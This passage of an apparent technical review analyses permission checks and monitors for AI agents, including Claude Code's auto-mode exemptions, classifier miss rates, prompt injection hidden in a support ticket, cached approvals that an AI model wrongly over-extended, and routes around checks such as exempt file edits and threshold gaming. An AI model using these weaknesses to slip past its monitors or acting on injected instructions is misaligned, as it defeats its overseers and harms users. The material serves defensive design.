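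The test may exaggerate the harm from these edits, since deleting a line from a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a real cloud store. But some projects keep files that another program acts on, such as a description of the servers a company wants to run. Ji and colleagues point to this kind of project, and they are right that version control is less reassuring there, because the servers may be gone by the time someone reads the change.

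The classifier's own misses also varied with how broadly the prompt described the targets. Auto mode missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it used the broadest description. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats large batches as suspicious and doesn't check whether each target belongs to the user. This explanation is tentative, because the mix of jobs accounts for part of the difference. But it fits the design, because information about who owns a target usually comes from tool output, which the harness removes.

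### Why 81% doesn't refute 17%

Ji and colleagues state that their figures and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. Their 81.0% includes edits that skipped the classifier, while Anthropic's table covers only the classifier's performance. The closer match for Anthropic's 17% is 70.3%, but those two rates also come from very different cases. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and made vague requests, which is close to the hardest kind of case for the classifier.

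The false-alarm rates differ for similar reasons. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 calls were presumably routine, whereas nearly every safe action in the stress test resembled a harmful one. When the agent retried a blocked command, each attempt also counted separately.

Neither test measures the miss rate on another team's system. A team whose agents mostly edit source code is probably closer to Anthropic's figures, while a team that lets agents tidy up shared servers on vague instructions has reason to worry about the higher ones. In the stress test, agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% they completed safely with no permission checks.

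### Asking a person every time

The obvious uniform design is to have the user approve each action. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of prompts, and later in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they approved 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when a question seems worth it.

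Many users also remove the prompts on their own. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and many of these rules covered a whole interpreter. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Defenders of exemptions warn about improvised bypasses like these, which are already widespread in Claude Code.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

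The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands the testers refused got past the classifier, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands after 50 or more prompts, but only about 17% even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

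In the formula, m_u is 86.4% with a person as the uniform check, and m_g is 11% with the classifier on the remaining traffic. Auto mode is therefore safer than asking a person as long as fewer than 85% of harmful actions are exempt edits. Even the file-deletion job is well below that limit.

However, the comparison supports using the classifier but not exempting file edits from it. If the classifier also reviewed every edit, it would beat both designs, and the break-even value of b would again be zero. The study tested shell commands, which already go to tier 3, so it gives no information about harm through file edits.

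Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the post announcing a change to its product. The design is still fair in important respects, because the person and the classifier judged the same commands, and testers who didn't know the purpose couldn't fake vigilance. The study didn't measure how carefully people guard their own files, because the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of theirs to lose. The post gives no false-alarm rate for the person or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March makes that explanation unlikely, but it comes from a different set of calls and an earlier version.

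Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### The tiers since the spring

When auto mode came out, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Less than five months later, on 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under a health-privacy configuration.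 Nearly everyone who hasn't changed a setting now gets an exemption that users previously had to opt into.

The three tiers still stand, but the documentation lists several exceptions that narrow the exempt ones:

- Writes to protected paths go to the classifier even if the user has a rule that allows them. These paths include Claude Code's own settings, version-control data and files that run when a shell starts.
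- The first time the agent's file tools read something outside the project folder, Claude Code asks the user.
- No allow rule can approve a deletion command that Claude Code recognises as aimed at the home folder or the root of the disk.
- If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

The protected paths address much of what Mindgard objected to, because they cover many of the files that can change the agent's settings or make something run later. The list omits ordinary data files like the one in the stress test, so edits to them would still skip the classifier. It also omits Makefiles, which tell a build program what commands to run. The classifier does check some edits later. For example, if the agent changes an automated workflow so that it would leak a secret, the classifier blocks the commit or push that would put the change into effect.

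New features can also open new routes. With an option called Code Mode, Claude writes a program and the classifier reviews it once, before it runs. The classifier doesn't separately review the tool calls inside the program. A reviewer who worked from the March description would leave this route out of the inventory.

The classifier has changed too. It now runs on a newer model by default and receives the state of the project's version control before a command that could discard work. Permission from the user has to name the specific thing that makes an action dangerous, so "you can force-push" is no longer enough without the branch. That addresses the main weakness Anthropic found in March, and the error rates from March and April describe an older check. (The section on testing covers later attempts to defeat it, including an exercise by Apollo Research.)

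A check that judges a command by its text can still be wrong, because the same command can do different things in different projects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes old build files but can delete the source code if the project's Makefile defines "clean" that way. Anthropic's classifier has access to the Makefile's contents through the earlier tool calls if the agent wrote the file during the session, but it has no copy of a Makefile that was already there.

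Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Six existing systems let the harm through in 35% to 94% of the tasks. One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so its score doesn't measure the product's performance. Their own system runs each command in a container without network access, gives a model a report of what changed, and restores the old state if the model rejects the changes. It let harm through in 7.8% of tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Restoring the old state works for changes inside a container, but it can't undo a sent email.

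### Codex draws the line elsewhere

OpenAI's Codex also has a reviewing model and an exempt zone, but a sandbox sets the zone's boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system limits what Codex can touch, typically to the current project folder, and that network access is off by default. Actions inside the sandbox need no review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that judges requests to act outside it. Vaughan's (2026) *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* adds that this reviewer can't widen the sandbox itself. Codex exempts more than Claude Code does, since shell commands that stay inside the sandbox also skip review. But the operating system limits the damage from exempt actions, which lowers L_b, the loss from a successful attack on the bypass path. Claude Code users can add a sandbox for shell commands too. The harmful edits in the stress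 test would probably have skipped review in either product, because the file was inside the project folder.

### The reviewer's verdict

Whether an exemption is acceptable depends mostly on what an exempt action can damage and whether anyone can undo it.

| Exemption | Verdict | Condition or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools that only read | Defensible | Check every route by which the agent could send out what it has read |
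| Narrow rules written by the user | Defensible | The agent can't change what the command does by editing a file |
| Rules that allow any shell command or a whole interpreter | Not defensible | Keep them switched off, as auto mode does |
| Edits to source code | Defensible | Commit the files before the session, and review changes before they take effect |
| Edits to files that another program acts on automatically | Not defensible | Send these edits to the classifier |
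| Sessions with all permissions bypassed | Defensible only in isolation | Use a container with no internet access and nothing valuable in it |

The condition on source code requires more than using version control, which can only restore what somebody has committed. If the agent overwrites a data file that the project excludes from version control, the earlier contents are lost. A team can meet this condition fairly easily, but the shop can't meet a similar one for its staff lane because a refund has no earlier version to restore.

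A user could try to protect a sensitive file by telling Claude to leave it alone. The classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block, but it doesn't review ordinary edits in the project folder. The documentation also warns that the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule where the user needs a guarantee. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) also distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules, which the software enforces.

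A deny rule is no use if the agent needs to edit the file. The user can instead move the file out of the project folder, so that edits to it go to the classifier. This is better than adding a rule that prompts a person each time, because the testers' results give little reason to rely on those prompts.

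## Building one check that every request passes

All five of the shop's routes to a refund can share the single check that the inventory called for, just before the payment company.

### Where the check runs

The check should run as close to the action as possible, since nothing examines what happens after the check. It also has to run where the agent can't change it.

A check inside the harness is easiest to write, because the harness already holds the conversation and the proposed call. It is safe only if the agent can't run code in the same process. *Agenra* relies on Python's object identities to keep the agent away from the policy, and acknowledges that this doesn't confine arbitrary Python code.

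A check is harder to tamper with if it runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes one called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). It offers the agent the same tools as the real tool servers, receives each call, and forwards only the calls it allows. It keeps its rules and records in its own process, where the agent can't edit them. But ARM can check only the calls that reach it, and Chinaei acknowledges that the operator has to route every call through it. The shop can enforce this by giving the payment company's key only to the check. The nightly retry job can then no longer issue a refund without going through the check.

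Agents that run shell commands may need a check at a lower level, since a call such as "run this script" reveals little about what the script does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) traces the requests that a command makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. A refund call already includes the order and the amount, so tracing would add little, and the shop should use the separate program.

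### Reducing the request to one form

A model might write the same value in different ways, such as "$4,000", "4000.00" or "4.000" for an amount. A program that uses American number formatting would read the last one as four, while one that uses German formatting would read it as four thousand. If the check and the payment tool read it differently, the shop could approve a $4 refund and pay $4,000. The check should therefore convert every argument to one standard form, evaluate that form, and pass exactly that form to the tool.

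Ameur and colleagues' program handles look-alike letters and invisible characters and decodes web addresses before it compares anything. But it at first compared a list of email recipients as one string, which let through an attacker's address at the end of the list. The researchers found the mistake by auditing the log of individual decisions.

Next, the check compares the call with a schema, which lists the fields a tool accepts and the type and range of each. For example, a refund amount must be a positive number of cents. The check should reject a call with an unknown field, because the tool might act on a field that the check didn't cover.

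Free text needs the most care. In their main test, Ameur and colleagues ran 200 attacks, each altering one argument of a call. Their check let 24 through, all of which altered text that the call carries, such as an email's subject or a file's contents. An attacker can therefore still put a phishing message in an email to the right person. ARM limits fields with names like "note" or "comment" to 100 characters and optional text fields to 50. That leaves less room for stolen data, but a phishing link fits in 50 characters.

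### Deciding on all the facts together

A request can pass several separate checks and still be wrong. For example, an employee is allowed to issue refunds, the order exists, and the card belongs to a real customer, but a different customer placed the order. The check has to test whether this employee, on this task, is allowed to refund this amount for this order to this card, and it has to account for where those values came from.

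Ameur and colleagues ran the same 200 attacks against partial versions of their check to measure what each kind of fact contributes. "Intent" here means a short record of what the user authorised, which a language model extracts from the request.

| What the check examines | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Origin of each argument | 101 (50.5%) |
| Intent | 74 (37.0%) |
| Origin and intent | 48 (24.0%) |
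| Origin and intent, with rules for database queries and refusal of unresolved web addresses | 24 (12.0%) |

All four versions allowed all 200 harmless counterparts of the attacks, and the full version refused 4 of 50 harder harmless requests. The test conditions were favorable because Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct intent and marked which documents contained injections, both of which a real deployment would have to work out.

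The check would also have to identify the arguments that decide whom or what a call reaches. A program that tried to infer them for tools from other developers missed 26%, and each missed argument would skip the strict rules. Developers should declare these arguments by hand, which takes a minute for a refund tool.

The check also needs to compare whole values. The prototype accepts any value that appears in the user's request, even as part of a longer value, so "ager@company.com" passes if the user wrote "manager@company.com". If the shop's check did the same, an employee who typed "ticket 4417" would appear to have authorised a refund of $441.

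### Refusing by default

When no rule covers a request, a check can either allow it or refuse it. Agenra refuses such requests, while the sample policies for Tether allow them. Allowing by default is more convenient for a coding agent that performs thousands of harmless file operations. Refusing by default is easy for a refund tool, because one rule can describe every legitimate refund.

Refusing unclear requests blocks more harmless ones when the check often can't tell what a request means. Ameur and colleagues tried 30 attacks and 30 harmless requests that depended on identifying a web address. The strict version, which refused unresolved addresses, stopped every attack but allowed only 14 of the harmless requests. A version that let unresolved addresses through allowed no more harmless requests, and five attacks succeeded. Asking the user about unresolved cases raised the harmless total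 to 28 with no successful attacks, but this result assumes that the user always answers correctly. That assumption is hard to accept, because the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

If the check has several parts, a refusal by any of them should be final. ARM has four layers: fixed limits, the origin of the data, rules derived from the tool's schema, and the operator's own rules. A call runs only if no layer blocks it. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the second stage can overturn a block by the first, so the check misses more overeager actions. But when every refusal is final, false alarms add up. Four independent layers that each block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 4%.

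The system should also refuse a request when the check crashes or takes too long to answer. Otherwise an attacker could overload the check to get requests past it. The shop can handle outages with a second copy of the check or the temporary emergency procedure described earlier.

Finally, the check should log every decision, with the call in standard form, the facts it used, the version of the policy and every rule that failed. ARM adds to each entry a hash of the previous one, which is a short value computed from that entry that almost any edit would change. Editing an old entry therefore breaks the chain of hashes. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the hashes too, so the shop should regularly copy the latest one to another system. It should also restrict access to the log, which will contain customers' details.

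### Between the check and the action

If something alters the call between the decision and the refund, the shop carries out a request that the check never approved. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Ameur and colleagues close this gap by tying the decision to the exact call. Before the check allows a call, it computes a hash of the tool's name and the arguments in standard form. Just before the tool runs, it computes the hash again and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. Changing the card or a single digit of the amount would change the hash.

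The hash protects only what goes into it. For a command like "make clean", whose effect depends on a Makefile, the approval should also include a hash of that file.

A hash also can't show that the facts behind a decision are still true. Suppose two requests for a $40 refund on the same $40 order arrive together. Each check finds that nobody has refunded the order yet, so both pass, both hashes match, and the shop pays $80. To prevent this, the check has to reserve the money as part of its decision. Similarly, when a permission has a limited number of uses, *Agenra* deducts one before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have had an effect. For the same reason, the shop should hold the $40 until the payment company confirms what happened.

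The same call sent twice has the same hash, so each approval also needs to expire after one use. Agenra's optional approvals do this, and they even lapse if the agent replaces the approved text with an identical copy it has just recomputed. That seems stricter than a refund needs, since the amount and the card matter here, not their history.

### A $4,000 refund to a new account

Suppose the hidden paragraph in ticket 4417 now asks for $4,000 to be sent to a new account, while the visible complaint is about a $60 toaster. An employee tells the agent to deal with the ticket, and the model proposes that refund. The shop's check applies this policy:

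```
limit = $100
if requester is the billing agent:
    limit = $200
if requester is staff, and her own message states this amount:
    limit = $500

allow refund(order, amount, destination) only if
    order exists
    and order.customer = task.customer
    and destination = order.card
    and 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded - order.reserved
    and amount <= limit
otherwise refuse
```

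The harness takes the requester from the login and the task's customer from its record of who sent the ticket, so neither value comes from the model. The table traces this request and an honest one, in which a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle.

| Step | Ticket 4417, hidden instructions | Ticket 4420, broken kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Staff | Customer |
| Model's proposal | Order "20817", "$4,000", "account 88-3120" | Order "#20951", "40 dollars", "card ending 2209" |
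| Standard form | 20817; 400,000 cents; account 88-3120 | 20951; 4,000 cents; stored card 2209 |
| Schema | Valid | Valid |
| Facts from the shop's records | Same customer; $60 paid by card 7316; nothing refunded | Same customer; $40 paid by card 2209; nothing refunded |
| Limit | $100, because the employee stated no amount | $100 |
| Decision | Refuse: wrong destination, more than the customer paid, over the limit | Allow, and reserve $40 |
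| Before the tool runs | Nothing to run | The hash matches, and the check marks the approval as used |
| Result | The log records three failed rules | The payment company returns $40 to card 2209 |

The $4,000 request breaks three rules, and any one of them would have stopped it. None of the rules requires the check to detect the hidden paragraph.

The rule about the employee's own message also fixes a weakness in the shop's earlier policy, which let hidden text trigger refunds up to the $500 staff limit whenever an employee opened the ticket. The limit is now $100 unless the employee has typed the amount herself. Staff have to type a few more characters for large refunds, which seems a fair tradeoff.

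The paragraph could still have contained a request for $60 back on the customer's own card, and that refund would pass the check even if the toaster works. The check can't block it because the policy has no rule about whether a customer deserves a refund. The shop could add a condition, such as requiring a record that the warehouse has received the returned item.

It could also remove the destination field from the tool and have the payment program look up the card from the order, so the model can't enter the wrong account.

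### What the main designs guarantee

The refund policy is short because the shop has a record to compare with each important value. Agents with more varied work need more general designs. For example, FIDES, part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, attaches labels to data, and CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. The guarantees below hold only if the labels, rules and other inputs are correct.

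| Design | Guarantee | Measured results |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Data with a forbidden label can't reach a protected tool | None in Microsoft's documentation |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't steer the plan | A simplified imitation stopped 126 of 200 attacks, and in another test refused 16 of 50 harmless requests |
| ARM | No call runs if any layer objects | Stopped three of three staged attacks; no false-alarm rate |
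| Agenra | Each effect needs unused permission from both the user and the application | Approved all 21 policy changes that preserved existing workflows and none of 30 that broke one |
| Tether | No other rule can override a required policy | Stopped every attack within its scope on two benchmarks; false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The imitation of CaMeL, written by Ameur and colleagues, inspects only four types of argument, and they make no claim about how the real system would compare.

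### Labels that spread

FIDES gives each piece of content two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for whether it is public, private or tied to a user's identity. When content is combined, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, as in Agenra. Each tool declares which labels it accepts.

In Microsoft's example, an assistant for a software project reads a public bug report that contains instructions to publish a file of secrets. The model may be fooled and read the file. But the file's contents are labelled private, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so the system blocks the comment whether or not the model recognises the attack.

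By default, FIDES treats unlabeled tool output as untrusted but public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true of trust but not of secrecy. If the shop forgot to label its customer lookup, FIDES would treat customers' addresses as public.

The main drawback is that labels spread. Once untrusted text enters the model's context, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless someone explicitly drops that text. The shop's agent nearly always starts from a ticket, so it could hardly ever use a refund tool that refused untrusted contexts. FIDES can ask a person instead of refusing, but then it would ask about nearly every refund.

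Sistla and colleagues reduce the spread of labels by labelling files separately from the agent's context. If a command copies a sensitive file, Tether labels the copy as sensitive but leaves the agent's context alone, because the contents never appeared in it. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. It still errs towards caution, assuming that data moved between two files if a script reads one and then writes the other.

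### Planning before reading

A system can also limit a ticket's influence by planning its steps before it reads the ticket. According to Chinaei, CaMeL derives the steps and the data flow from the user's request, and material the agent reads later can't change them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also cover this kind of separation in their 2025 paper on design patterns for agents.

In the shop, a planner given only the words "please deal with ticket 4417" might plan to look up the order, compare the complaint with it, and either refund the customer or pass the ticket to a person. The hidden paragraph couldn't add a step that emails out the customer list. It might still supply a false complaint or an inflated refund amount, so the shop would still need its check on values.

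The separation suits tasks with predictable steps. It is awkward when the next step depends on what the ticket asks for, because the plan has to cover every kind of ticket in advance. It also requires developers to build the agent differently, whereas they can put a monitor like ARM in front of an existing agent.

FIDES offers a partial version. By default, it replaces untrusted text with a reference, and a second model with no tools summarizes the text. If the second model follows hidden instructions in the text, it can only produce more text, which FIDES also labels as untrusted. This design requires an additional model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

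### What a refusal gives away

Chinaei designed ARM to address a leak that labels on returned data don't catch, in which refusals themselves reveal information. Suppose hidden text makes the shop's agent attempt refunds on other people's order numbers. If the check explains some refusals by saying that no such order exists and others by saying that the order belongs to another customer, the model can tell which numbers are real. It could then include those numbers in its reply to the attacker, even though the check never released a record.

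ARM's remedy is to link each refusal to the agent's next call and refuse that call too. Chinaei acknowledges that this can block a harmless call that comes next and miss a leak that comes a few calls later. The published algorithm may also have a worse problem. It links the second refusal to the call after it in the same way, so one refusal could apparently block the rest of the session.

An agent can make good use of the reason for a refusal, although giving the same message every time is simpler. In one test by Wu and colleagues, an agent was told that its command was refused because it would lose data from a database. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the job that the user needed. The shop can decide which reasons to give by whose information they reveal. It can tell a customer that he asked for more than he paid, but it shouldn't let him find out whether somebody else's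 order exists. An order number that doesn't exist and one that belongs to another customer should therefore get the same message, and the shop should record the true reason only in the log.

### What a proof covers

Agenra and Tether are policy languages with cores written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. The proofs rule out some mistakes that are easy to make as a policy grows.

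Sistla and colleagues prove that in Tether, adding a permissive rule can't cancel a refusal, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action leaves the security labels unchanged. In Agenra, the order of permissions does matter, because the monitor counts each action against the first matching permission that has uses left.

An example from *Agenra*, adapted here to refunds, shows how this can produce surprising results. Suppose a task has one permission to refund order B once, followed by another to refund order A once. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either order. If the agent refunds A first, it uses up the extended permission and can no longer refund B, although the original permissions allowed that sequence. The agent can also now refund A twice, which the original permissions did not allow.

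Agenra can prove that a policy change preserves every sequence of calls the old policy allowed, but this doesn't make the change safe. Raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserved all the old sequences but let the agent send the report twice. A team that revises a policy has to test both that honest work still passes and that forbidden actions still fail.

The proofs also cover only the Lean code. Agenra relies on unproved Python code to translate policies and call the tools. Tether relies on its tracing program to interpret system calls correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested this with randomly generated sequences of file operations. Tether's perfect score against attacks excludes those that involve things it can't trace in detail, such as database queries. It also excludes harmful actions that break no rule about the flow of data, such as an undeserved refund.

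### Judging a command by its text or by its effects

Checking a call's arguments works only when they show what the call will do, and the text of a shell command may not. Caper, a sandbox system by Wu and colleagues, instead uses a model to assess the command's effects.

Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless version with the same request and the same command, and only the code that the command runs is different. The table shows how one approving model performed when given different information.

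| What the model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Giving the model more of the conversation made it more suspicious of everything. Showing it predicted effects prevented about as much harm as showing it observed ones, but only the observed effects helped it recognise the harmless twins.

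The last row has the best result, but these tasks probably make ignoring the conversation look better than it is. The harm in them is always the loss of a file that nobody asked to have deleted or overwritten. If users sometimes did want a file deleted, the model would need to see their request to tell wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

The advantage was smaller on a second benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied harm. Harm still occurred in 6.7% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% with five systems that judge text and 19.7% without approval. Caper also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%.

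Reporting effects to the model added little time or expense to its approval decisions. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report of effects and 3.3 seconds without it. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The total cost per task was 1.9 cents with the report and 1.7 cents without it, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent with no approval. At about ten decisions per task, approval adds roughly half a minute, which a programmer might tolerate for a long job but not for a quick question.

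Caper also closes the gap between check and action for changes inside the sandbox. If the model approves a command's result, Caper keeps that result instead of running the command again. But a harmful program might detect the sandbox, wait to do damage, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt in these ways.

Tether also examines effects in a sandbox, but applies fixed rules to them. Its decisions are repeatable, and text inside a file can't override its rules. A model can judge whether a deletion fits what the user asked for, which is hard to write as a rule. For an agent that runs other people's scripts, it makes sense to use fixed rules for secrets and protected files, and a model for the changes those rules allow. The shop's refund tool needs neither kind of sandbox check, because its arguments already specify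 the effect and a real payment can't be tried in a sandbox.

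## Varying the depth of checking without exempting anything

Every refund in the shop now passes one check, but a $5 refund doesn't need as much attention as a $500 one. A designer can run slow checks such as human review on fewer requests, reuse earlier decisions, let the agent continue while a decision is pending, or match the check to the type of action. Each of these methods lets requests skip the check under a particular condition, often after somebody makes a small change to save more time.

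### What a cascade misses

Suppose a cascade has two stages and blocks a request only if both flag it. Let m₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage clears, and m₂ the share of the remaining harmful requests that the second stage clears. The combined miss rate is

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

For false alarms, let f₁ be the share of harmless requests that the first stage flags, and f₂ the share of those that the second stage then blocks. The combined false-alarm rate is

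f = f₁ × f₂

The second stage can therefore only add misses and remove false alarms. Applying the formulas to Anthropic's error rates for auto mode gives the second stage's own rates.

| Error | First stage | Both stages | Second stage, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |

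The 11% is rough because it comes from only 52 actions. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The first stage should flag too much, because a false alarm there only leads to a second check, while the second stage can't catch what the first stage misses. Even a perfect second stage would only reduce the 17% miss rate to 6.6%.

Suppose Anthropic made the first stage less strict, so that it flagged only 1% of harmless calls but missed 20% of overeager actions. If the second stage performed as before, the cascade would miss 29% of overeager actions instead of 17%, but it would send 100 of every 10,000 harmless calls to the second stage instead of 850. The miss rate might be a little lower than 29%, since the actions that still reached the second stage would probably be the more obvious ones, but it couldn't fall below 20%.

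A designer who worries more about misses can block whatever either stage flags. The second stage must then examine everything the first stage clears, which is nearly all the traffic, so the cascade saves very little.

Auto mode also makes false alarms less disruptive. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can look for another way to do the job, so a wrong refusal usually leads to only one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. The limit matters because each retry gives a harmful action another chance to get through. If the check misses 17% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Mistakes on nearly identical attempts are unlikely to be independent, but a system can also count refusals for each target as a precaution.

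### A first stage that costs almost nothing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to defend its chat models against jailbreaks. These are prompts that get a model to give out information it should refuse, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older system judged questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless alone. A classifier that examines the whole exchange addressed this, but it needed 50% more computing.

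To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller model that checked all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to a second model. The new system cost 5.4 times less to run. Using a newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, and the two-stage design accounted for the other factor of about 1.8. The small model made up about 77% of the new system's cost, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

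The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model already computes while it writes. The paper's figures for one open model imply that a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing than a small separate classifier. The probe screens all exchanges and escalates about 5.5% of them.

| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
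|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline saving is 40-fold relative to the second row, but about 29-fold relative to the older system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the checks add about 1% to the compute needed to run the chat model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

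The fall in refusals depends even more on which older system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published for the first generation to 0.05%. But the version of the older system in the table refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in which the classifier judged real traffic alongside the live service. It includes any correct refusals, so wrong refusals were at most 0.05% of traffic.

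The red-team results are encouraging but based on few events. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and a weakness counted as serious if it worked on more than five. In about 1,736 hours they found one, which didn't work on all eight. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The data don't firmly show that the final system is stronger, but they give no sign that examining only 5.5% of exchanges closely made it weaker. However, experts outside the bounty programme broke the version with the small model on all the questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

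In the final chat system, unlike in auto mode, the first stage's result still counts after escalation. The probe's score makes up 55% of the verdict on an escalated exchange, and the classifier's score 45%, so a very high probe score can outweigh a fairly low classifier score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why the combination works. The combination can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe cleared, because only escalated exchanges reach the classifier.

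The shop can't build a probe if it rents its model from a company that doesn't expose those internal numbers. Its first stage is the refund policy, which every refund has to pass, and refunds over $80 then go to the reviewer. Someone who learns the threshold will ask for $79. Besides limiting each customer's total, the shop can send a random 5% of smaller refunds to the reviewer. If someone makes ten $79 claims, there is then a 40% chance that she checks at least one.

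This cascade would let some requests skip the check if the first stage checked only who was asking, or if refunds went through unreviewed whenever the reviewer was busy. When the queue is too long, refunds should wait until they can be reviewed.

### Reusing a decision

*AgentBouncer* shows why designers want to store decisions. On average, a coding task without an attack produced 28,167 requests to the operating system or network that needed a decision. A preset profile handled 96.7% of them and stored decisions handled 3.3%, leaving fewer than eight for the language model. Without stored decisions, the model would have had to judge about 930 requests, taking roughly 50 minutes at its measured speed.

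AgentBouncer's exact cache stores the operation, its target, whether it reads or writes, and the decision. The cache empties when the run ends, because another task may warrant different permissions.

The promotion cache holds approvals that the model has extended to a whole folder. For example, if a test program writes a file in a temporary folder, one extended approval can cover the next hundred files it writes there. The model can't extend refusals, but a stored refusal for a particular file overrides the folder's approval. The model is instructed to extend an approval only if everything in the folder is equally safe.

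The model didn't always follow that instruction. In one run, it allowed a harmless search to read a file about the computer's processors, four levels down in the system folder /sys, and extended the approval to all of /sys. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without a new decision. That setting wasn't very secret, but the same mistake in a folder of customer records would be serious.

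Of the 340 attacks in the test, 36 succeeded, including 2 that stored decisions wrongly allowed. The attacks weren't designed to exploit the cache, so an attacker who knew how it worked might succeed more often. A stored approval for a script also covers later versions of it, as with the trusted folders that Mindgard criticised. *AgentBouncer* points out that a rewritten script still needs fresh permission to delete a file or contact an outside server. That is a real protection, provided no extended approval already covers the deletion.

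A few rules would keep stored decisions from becoming bypass paths:

- Store the requester, the task, the exact operation, its target and the version of the policy, and make a new decision if any of them differs.
- For a script or a settings file, store a fingerprint of the contents too.
- Delete approvals when the task ends, or earlier if the requester loses a permission.
- Extend an approval by one folder at most, unless the task created the larger folder itself.
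- Never reuse an approval for something that can run out, such as the money left to refund on an order.

The one-folder rule would have limited the approval in /sys to the folder about processors. It would also cause more calls to the model, but each call costs about a twentieth of a cent and takes about 3.3 seconds.

### Holding an effect until there is more evidence

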